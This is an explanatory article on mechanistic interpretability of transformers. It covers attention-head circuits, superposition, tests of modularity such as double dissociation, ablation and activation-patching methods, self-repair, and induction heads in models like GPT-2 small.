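# Modularity and interpretability of transformer components

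## The parts of a transformer and what would make one a module

The transformer is the neural-network design used in most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and, at each token, computes a score for every token that might come next. Engineers fix the network's layout in advance, with the same few parts repeated in each layer. Training then sets the weights, which are the numbers inside those parts, and engineers don't decide what each part ends up doing. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out by examining the trained network's weights and internal activity as well as its outputs.

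How hard it is to work out what a transformer's parts do depends a good deal on whether their jobs can be studied separately. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study, has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens. If each head did one thing regardless of the rest, 144 experiments would cover them, but if any combination of heads might matter, there are $2^{144}$ combinations to consider, roughly $10^{43}$. Modular systems also have a practical benefit, which Béna and Goodman (2025) describe in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. Damage to one part does not bring down the whole, and critical points of failure are easy to spot. Modularity matters to people who check models for safety, too. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that tests of behaviour can confirm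 that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Examining the model's internals might do better, provided they divide into pieces that a person can follow.

### One token's path through a block

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, or blocks. Each block holds an attention layer of 12 heads, followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network). A token enters as a list of 768 numbers, the sum of one learned vector for the token itself and another for its position in the text. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it arrives at layer $\ell$, then the block does this:

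$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

In these equations, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added, so a layer can erase earlier information only by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. After the last block, one more matrix turns the stream's 768 numbers into about 50,000 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary.

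Take the phrase "keep that in", which the model ought to continue with "mind". At the start, the stream at "in" holds information about the word "in" and its position, and nothing about "keep". Only attention moves information between positions, so some head has to carry a trace of "keep" across. The MLP layer then works on the enriched vector at "in", without access to any other position. Its formula is

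$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $W_1$ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each of the 3,072 separately, and $W_2$ brings the result back to 768. The 3,072 hidden units are the layer's neurons. Each one responds to a particular pattern in the stream and, when active, adds its own fixed direction to it.

### What one attention head computes

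A head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each shrink a 768-number vector to 64 numbers, the head size that *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) lists for GPT-2. The fourth, $W_O$, expands 64 numbers back to 768. Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$. The head first scores how relevant each earlier position $j$ is to position $i$, and then turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

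$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{64}} = \frac{x_i^\top\,(W_Q^\top W_K)\,x_j}{8}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The table of weights $A$ is the attention pattern. The head uses it to average what it extracts from the positions it attends to, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$:

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

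The four matrices act only in two pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the core of the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$ is the core of the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there and writes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives the example of a head that always attends to the previous token, whose OV circuit might convert "this token is X" into "the previous token was X".

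The split between the QK and OV circuits can cause errors. Elhage and colleagues found that a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit can make both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", but the OV circuit acts only on "keep", so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" in either case. The researchers often saw such errors in one-layer models without MLPs, where nothing downstream could correct them.

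Both products are 768-by-768 matrices, but each compresses its input to 64 numbers. The OV circuit can therefore read from at most 64 of the 768 dimensions at the source and write to at most 64 at the destination, not necessarily the same ones. The QK circuit has the same limit on both the query side and the key side. Two heads can share the residual stream without interacting if one writes only to dimensions the other does not read.

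Programmers usually implement the layer in a way that hides how separate the heads are. The code stacks the 64-number results of all 12 heads, $r^1$ to $r^{12}$, into one vector of 768 and multiplies it by a single large output matrix. Cut that matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns, though, and the multiplication becomes a sum:

$$\left[\,W_O^1 \;\; W_O^2 \;\cdots\; W_O^{12}\,\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \\ r^{12}\end{bmatrix} = \sum_{m=1}^{12} W_O^m\, r^m$$

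This equality is exact. Deleting one head removes one term and leaves the other 11 heads in that layer unchanged, so researchers can study a head on its own.

Components are less independent across layers. A head in the ninth layer reads a stream that holds the output of every head and MLP in earlier layers, so removing an early head changes what later heads receive. A small complication is that each layer normalises the stream before reading it, rescaling it by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Most analyses, including that of Barez and colleagues, treat this factor as constant for any given input.

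Newer models vary these parts. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 replaces single MLPs with collections of smaller "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. The parts still add their outputs to a common stream.

### Crowding in the residual stream

The 12 heads in one layer could in principle write to separate subspaces of the residual stream, since each writes 64 dimensions and together they would exactly fill the stream's 768. The components of the whole model can't all be separated this way, because its 144 heads write 9,216 dimensions and its 12 MLP layers contain 36,864 neurons, all sharing the same 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected the demand for space in the stream to be very high, and the stream to be unusually hard to interpret directly.

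Individual parts are often hard to interpret too. A neuron or head is polysemantic if it responds to, or does, several apparently unrelated things. For example, a neuron might be active on both legal citations and recipes, and affect the model's output in each case. Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are, which is best discussed with the evidence on single neurons.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. Suppose the network represents each property of the text, or feature, as a direction in the stream. In 768 dimensions, only 768 directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but far more can be nearly at right angles. If few features are active at once, they interfere little with each other, and the network can store many more features than it has dimensions. Any single neuron then responds to several features. Barez and colleagues stress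 that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool for separating overlapping features. An SAE is a second network that learns to approximate an activation vector $h$ as $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ form a large dictionary of feature directions and $z$ lists how strongly each is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. A dictionary 32 times as wide as GPT-2 small's residual stream would have 24,576 features, nearly all of them zero on any one token. SAE features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, though many may be illusory or have no causal role in the model.

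### Four things that "modular" can mean

People who call a part of a network modular may mean different properties, and a part can have one without the others.

Researchers who call part of a transformer a module often mean that it is selective, meaning it is active for one function and quiet for the rest. Selectivity is easy to measure because it requires only recording the part's activity. But a part's activity can track a function without producing it. Béna and Goodman borrow a comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, who note that a car's speedometer follows its speed closely but reveals little about what moves the car.

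A part is necessary for a function if the function fails without it. This is a causal property, so testing for it requires damaging or removing the part (ablation). Necessity alone is not very informative. GPT-2's table of token vectors is necessary for everything the model does, but that would be an odd reason to call it a module for grammar. A negative result is also ambiguous. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, removed the three heads in GPT-2 small that contributed most to supplying a missing name at the end of a sentence. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured in logits, dropped by only 5% because other heads compensated.

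A third property of a module is that removing it leaves other functions intact. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) distinguishes weights that are responsible for a task from weights that are exclusive to it. A set of weights may suffice for addition and also be used for multiplication.

Finally, there is modularity of wiring, where connections are dense inside a part and sparse between it and the rest. It is tempting to assume that function follows wiring. Béna and Goodman tested the assumption on a small network with two halves of 25 neurons each. Each half received its own image of a digit, and the task required the halves to exchange little more than one bit. The experimenters varied the share $p$ of possible connections between the halves that actually existed. The standard index of structural modularity for this network is

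$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the halves have no connections at all. Even above $Q = 0.4$, which means that fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections were present, the halves specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only close to the maximum. This is a toy network and not a transformer, but it is enough to show that a wiring diagram cannot settle what the parts do.

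For inspecting a transformer, it is useful to define a module as a part, or set of parts, that is necessary for one function and that an experimenter can disturb with little effect on other functions.

### Why double dissociation is the strongest test

The test that fits this definition, double dissociation, comes from the study of brain injury. If damage to region A impairs task X and spares task Y, the result is a single dissociation. Region A may be specialised for X, but Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, explains that the two tasks may instead draw on the same resources and differ only in how much they require. Mild damage to a shared system will then impair the harder task first. A double dissociation adds the reverse case, in which damage to a region B impairs Y and spares X. In the textbook example, lesions to Broca's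 area impair speech production and lesions to Wernicke's area impair speech comprehension.

The reverse case rules out the explanation that both tasks depend on a single resource. Suppose they do, and call the resource $r$. Assume that having more of it never lowers performance on either task. Damage at A leaves an amount $r_A$, and damage at B leaves $r_B$. If X fares worse after damage at A than after damage at B, then $r_A < r_B$. If Y fares worse after damage at B than after damage at A, then $r_B < r_A$. Both cannot be true, so no single resource of this kind explains the results. Schmidt and Biafora prove the equivalent result for measures of visual awareness in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (2023).

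Csordás and colleagues found a double dissociation in a small feed-forward network that they trained to do two separate additions, each on its own pair of numbers. They searched for the weights that each sum depended on, then deleted each set in turn. Deleting the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on it from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. Deleting the weights for the second sum left accuracy at 92% on the first and 21% on the second. The two sets of weights are separable, but they do the same thing, because the network had learned addition twice. A double dissociation therefore shows that two tasks rely on different parts of a system, but not whether those parts do different kinds of work.

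A double dissociation does not prove that two functions use fully separate machinery. They may share most of a network and rely on different parts of the rest, which is why Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, speak of relative independence. They also note the objection that patient studies depend on whatever injuries patients happen to have. This objection is much weaker for artificial networks, where the experimenter chooses the damage, measures every task before and after, and can restore the network and repeat the test. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, accordingly adopt double dissociation as the gold standard and treat selectivity as a proxy for it. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to groups of neurons in large language models in *Modular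 Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*.

### Heads and layers as candidate modules

A transformer's architecture divides it into layers and attention heads, so these are the obvious places to look for modules. Designers chose these divisions largely to make computation efficient, though, and training does not favor networks in which each head has its own function or each function is completed within one layer.

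The wiring of GPT-2 small suggests that its layers are not modules. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats the model's 144 heads as a network in which an earlier head can influence a later one through its queries, keys or values. Of the 28,512 possible links, 1,051 remained after a statistical test. The heads fell into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the model's 12 layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, so the grouping matches at least some of what was already known about function. Given Béna and Goodman's result, the other communities need ablation tests before anyone calls them modules.

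Single heads also look doubtful as units. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained substitutes for the attention layers of an 18-layer transformer, using 100,000 features that could each draw on any mixture of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. They described the work as preliminary and called the result a moderate update in favour of the idea that attention functions are spread over several heads.

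The same is true of neurons. In a layer with two neurons, one function might use the direction $(1, 1)$ and another $(1, -1)$. Both neurons take part in both functions, so deleting either neuron damages both functions. But the two directions are at right angles, so removing all activity along $(1, 1)$ abolishes the first function and leaves the second intact. Saha and colleagues argue on these grounds that a network of unspecialised neurons may still be modular, with modules that lie along directions that combine neurons.

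## Finding out what a component does by changing it

Deciding whether a head, a neuron or a direction is a module requires changing it and measuring the effect. Observation alone can mislead, even for attention heads, whose attention patterns are tables of weights that anyone can plot. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts the 2019 debate over what these patterns explain. Clark and colleagues found heads that appeared to track grammar, for example by linking verbs to their objects ("baked" to "cake"). Jain and Wallace then showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often changed little. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model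 relies on; an attention map can be plausible without being faithful.

An attention pattern doesn't establish what a head does, partly because the pattern comes from the QK circuit. It shows where the head attends but not what the OV circuit copies from there. A head could put 90% of its attention on a comma and add almost nothing to the residual stream, or add something that no later component uses. Correlations are no better evidence, because a neuron's activity can track a function without producing it, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without moving the car.

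### Removing a component's output

Ablation, the simplest intervention, removes a component. Because the residual stream is a sum, this means replacing one of its terms with a value the experimenter chooses. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. Kadem and Zheng describe an experiment in which Michel and colleagues zeroed the 144 heads of BERT, an early Google language model, one at a time and found that most contributed little.

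The choice of replacement matters. Suppose a head always writes between 4 and 6 along some direction, and the exact value carries information. Later layers have learned to work with a value near 5. Zeroing the head removes the information, but it also removes the constant 5, which may do damage on its own. Mean ablation removes the information but keeps the constant. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls mean ablation slightly more principled for the related reason that zero has no special meaning for an activation.

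An average can be unrealistic too, for instance 5 when the head only ever writes 4 or 6. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) attributes this argument against both zeros and means to Chan and colleagues. Resampling avoids the problem for the component itself, since it uses a value the head produced on another real input. But that value also carries information from the other input, so the experimenter needs to average the results over many such inputs.

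### Patching between two prompts

Ablation shows that a component matters, but not what for. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations also reflect that the text is in English and states a fact about a place, and ablating a component could spoil the answer by disrupting any of this information. Activation patching narrows down the possibilities by copying in an activation from a run on a second prompt that differs in a chosen respect. Using "The Louvre is in" as the second prompt tests for information about the landmark, while using "Il Colosseo è dentro" tests for information about the language.

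*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure, which takes three runs. First, the experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores its activations. Second, the experimenter runs the model on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". Third, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the clean run. The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

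Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt, and 2.0 on the corrupted prompt after patching one head. The share that the head restores is

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}=\frac{2.0+1.0}{3.0+1.0}=75\%$$

Clean information from this one head is nearly sufficient to bring back the answer. The 75% should not be read as the head's share of the computation, because another head might also restore 75% when patched alone.

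Patching the head's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the head is necessary. Suppose this lowers the logit difference only from 3.0 to 2.6, which is 10% of the gap between the two runs. The head is then hardly necessary, even though it is nearly sufficient, perhaps because other heads carry the same information. Researchers call this noising, and they call patching from the clean run into the corrupted run denoising.

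Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the difference between noising, which corrupts a component, and denoising, which restores it. If the output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it but restoring only one does nothing, so noising finds both components and denoising finds neither. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the output back but corrupting only one has no effect, so only denoising finds them.

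The size of the disagreement is measurable. The example involves four runs:

| | Rest of the model on the clean prompt | Rest of the model on the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Head's activation from the clean prompt | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Head's activation from the corrupted prompt | 2.6 | −1.0 |

Denoising measures the change down the right-hand column, 3.0, and noising measures the change down the left-hand column, 0.4. The noising effect minus the denoising effect is an interaction term, $3.0-2.0-2.6+(-1.0)=-2.6$, which measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that this term is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly, and that it tends to shrink as the two prompts become more alike.

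They also found interactions this large in practice. In GPT-2 small, on the task of supplying a missing name, one head ranked first among the model's 144 heads by denoising, with a score of 2.575, but twelfth by noising, with a score of 0.294. In GPT-2 medium, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15 on this task. On a grammar task whose prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings in GPT-2 small were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.996.

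Patching can only detect components that respond to whatever differs between the two prompts, so using near-identical prompts is not a general remedy. In the missing-name task, the correct completion of "John and Mary … John" is "Mary". If the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name, so the components that detect repetition respond in much the same way to both prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that when they noised with such prompts, all four of the circuit's induction heads ranked outside the top 26. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names instead, one of those heads ranked second.

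### Following one connection at a time

An ordinary patch reaches every later component that reads the stream. If patching head A changes the output, A may have written to the output directly, or it may have changed what a later head B does. B's input is a sum that includes A's output, so path patching can separate these cases by changing A's term only in the copy that B reads. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the method as patching the edges of the network's computational graph, whereas ordinary patching changes its nodes.

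Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish mediation from calibration. In mediation, component A affects the output through component B. In calibration, A writes to the output directly, while B reads A's signal and boosts or partly cancels it. Patching whole components gives the same result for both, but only calibration has a direct path from A to the output.

Each of the 28,512 possible links between GPT-2 small's heads needs its own run for every pair of prompts, so testing them all takes a lot of computation. Automated circuit search deals with this by working backwards from the output and discarding links that don't matter.

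### Estimating every patch at once

Even patching single components becomes expensive in large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing them exactly would take 2.7 billion runs. Attribution patching replaces all of these with a linear estimate. If $a$ is a component's activation and $\mathcal{L}$ is the score, then the estimated effect of noising it is

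$$\hat I = (a_{\text{corrupted}}-a_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}}$$

that is, the difference in activation multiplied by the gradient of the score. One run on each prompt supplies the activations, and a single backward pass supplies the gradients for every component.

The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the rate it has at the clean activation, which is often false for attention. Suppose a head can attend to two positions, and the attention score of one is 8 higher than the other's. The softmax gives the higher-scoring position a weight of 0.9997, and its slope there is only about 0.0003. If the patch lowers that position's attention score by 10, its weight drops to 0.12, but the linear estimate predicts a drop of only 0.003. A query or key that controls where the head attends can therefore look irrelevant. Kramár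 and colleagues fix this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that.

The estimate can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the total becomes 0.01, a tenth of the correct value. The remedy is to repeat the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time to disrupt the cancellation, and then average the absolute values of the results.

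In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives, and the fixes helped further. It should be used as a filter, followed by exact patching of the highest-scoring components to identify any it overrated. But a component that it wrongly scored near zero may never be checked, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the remaining components, which gives a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be.

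### Self-repair

Exact interventions can also miss important components, because later parts of the model may compensate for what the experimenter removes. Measuring this compensation requires distinguishing a component's direct effect on a token's logit from its total effect. The direct effect is the amount the component's own output adds to the logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when the experimenter ablates the component and lets later layers respond. One would expect the total effect to be larger, since removing an important component should also disrupt the components that depend on it.

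McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the reverse in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and resample-ablated its attention and MLP layers one at a time, replacing each layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They compared every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. When they removed an attention layer that raised the right answer's logit, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

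Wang and colleagues had seen similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout caused it, because dropout randomly switches off units during training and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They conjectured that training might occasionally break components, which would have a similar effect, but they did not test the idea.

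Removing a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) therefore ablated single heads on ordinary training text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B and several other models. It defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens the prediction improved without the head.

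Some of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final stream by a scale $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens it, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more:

$$\text{logit}_{\text{ablated}}=\frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit}_{\text{clean}}+\Delta\mathrm{DE}\right)$$

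where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The new logit is $1.02\times14.5=14.79$, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as rough.

Neurons that oppose the head account for more of the repair. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts $0.7x$, then ablating the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often did much of the repair on a given token, but which neurons did so varied between prompts. For one well-repaired head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

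Rushing and Nanda also discuss a broader explanation they call iterative inference, in which each layer acts to reduce the remaining error in the model's current prediction, so if one head fails to do a job, the next head able to do it does so. This fits the finding that some heads write less when they receive their own output as input. But the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token.

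Whether later components react to the loss at all is now in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the opposition is always present and that ablation merely releases it. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they set them to graded levels $\lambda$, from +1 (the normal value) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite verdict). A backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then jump. A standing counterweight should follow a straight line:

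$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda,\qquad \gamma<0$$

where $E$ is the downstream unit's contribution to the correct verdict. Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three levels also predicted the levels in between fairly well. This is good evidence against sudden switching in these units, but it comes from a single task and from units chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, so the account may not cover every backup.

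Ablating one head at a time gives misleading results when two heads can each do the same job, because removing either one does little harm and both look unimportant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using the missing-name task, where Wang and colleagues had seen other heads compensate for the three main ones. With the main heads removed, the known backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

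To find backups, they ablate each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. However, the researcher has to know the main heads beforehand. Across a wider set of mechanisms, the ranking correlated only weakly with directly measured repair (0.12 on average).

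Self-repair weakens the tests for modularity. It can hide that a head is necessary for a function, and it can make damage look more selective than it is, since a function may survive only because other components compensate. Rushing and Nanda point out that this is less of a problem for finding the most important heads. Repair is usually partial, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out.

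### Other ways a test can mislead

Interventions can put a model into states that no text would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Suppose that the head from the earlier example, which writes between 4 and 6, writes 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones. Zero is then far below the value for "false", so it is not a neutral setting. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, where −1 means a complete reversal, zeroing the head on a true statement sets it to −5.

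Corrupted prompts can cause the same problem. Early experiments on factual recall corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in another real subject. When they used noise in GPT-2 XL and then restored groups of MLP layers, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which suggested that the model retrieves facts there. With real subjects, the peak was only a fifth to half as high. In the missing-name task, noise also made one early head appear harmful, although earlier work had found it helpful. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in real tokens.

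The choice of score also affects which components patching detects. If the corrupted prompt has already pushed the probability of the right answer down to 1%, a component that lowers it further to 0.1% changes the probability by less than one percentage point. In logits, the same change is 2.3. With swapped names, Zhang and Nanda detected both of the known heads that work against the right name when they used logit difference, but only one when they used probability. Logit difference compares only two tokens, however, so it misses some changes. It stays the same if a patch raises the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" equally, or if a patch makes "London" the model's top answer without changing the gap between the other two.

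A patch can even change the output through a pathway that the model was not using. This is mainly a risk when the experimenter patches a direction that combines several neurons. Imagine two neurons, $u$ and $v$. Neuron $u$ is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, but nothing downstream reads it. Neuron $v$ strongly affects the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. Neither neuron helps the model tell these prompts apart. Now patch the direction $(1,1)$ from the clean run into the corrupted one:

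$$(-1,\,0)\;+\;(1,\,1)\;=\;(0,\,1)$$

The patch has switched on $v$, so the output changes and the direction appears to carry the information. Copying both neurons in full would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the output unchanged. Ahmad and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether such dormant pathways explain actual results. Patching the whole component as well as the direction is a useful check, because an effect that appears only for the direction may be an artefact of switching on a dormant pathway.

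## Attention heads with a recognisable job

The best-understood attention head is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once in a text, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" comes up. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in 2021, in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Later studies found heads with the same behaviour in much larger models.

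### How two heads continue a sequence

In the sequence A B … A, where A is "Mrs" and B is "Dursley", the induction mechanism needs two heads in different layers to predict B. At B, a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends one position back and writes information about A into the residual stream. The stream at B then encodes both the token B and the fact that it follows A. At the second A, the induction head's query matches positions marked as following A, so the head attends to B. Its OV circuit copies B, which raises B's logit.

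Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the vectors for the two tokens, $P$ the OV matrix of the previous-token head, and $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ the QK matrix of the induction head. Leaving out position and scaling, the second A scores B as follows:

$$e_A^\top M\,(e_B + P e_A) = e_A^\top M e_B + e_A^\top M P\, e_A$$

The last term compares A with itself, so training can make it large for every token at once, whatever B is. This is why an induction head can continue sequences that never occurred in training. Without the previous-token head, that term disappears and the score depends only on A and B. Ordinary one-layer transformers therefore can't form induction heads.

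Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour because the weights of larger models are harder to read. They fed each model a random string of tokens twice. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token in the first copy (prefix matching) and make that token more likely as the next prediction (copying). Because the string is random, the model can't just be reciting a familiar phrase.

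### Sudden formation, and the link with in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether these heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Their measure was how much easier prediction becomes further into a text:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss on the $t$-th token, in nats (natural-logarithm units). Across 34 transformers, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training loss. One-layer models showed none of this.

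The models' predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley".

Two things that appear together need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

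$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

with $\alpha$ learned separately for each head and $\sigma(\alpha)$ between 0 and 1. A head can then match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner.

Ablation gave the most direct evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Oddly, removing most of the other heads increased it. The likely reason is that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more for the context to put right, which is a weakness of the measure. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models. There are more heads to test in a large model and each run costs more, so by their estimate a model 1,000 times the size needs about 10,000 times the computation. They graded their own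 evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Even literal copying involves more than the highest-scoring heads. In GPT-2 small, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* attributes only 60.8% of the gain from induction to the five known induction heads. Other heads in the same community also contribute, although ablating any one of them alone has almost no effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the top induction head impaired copying in small open models, but that removing the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell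 by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. An MLP layer is much larger than one head, so this result doesn't show that the MLP is the main mechanism, but it is evidence against treating the induction head as self-contained.

### Induction heads or function-vector heads?

In-context learning usually means inferring a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, a model given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" should answer "slow". Copying can't produce that answer, since "slow" is not in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads that carry a compact representation of the task. On few-shot prompts, these heads attend mostly to the example answers, much as induction heads might, but several did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

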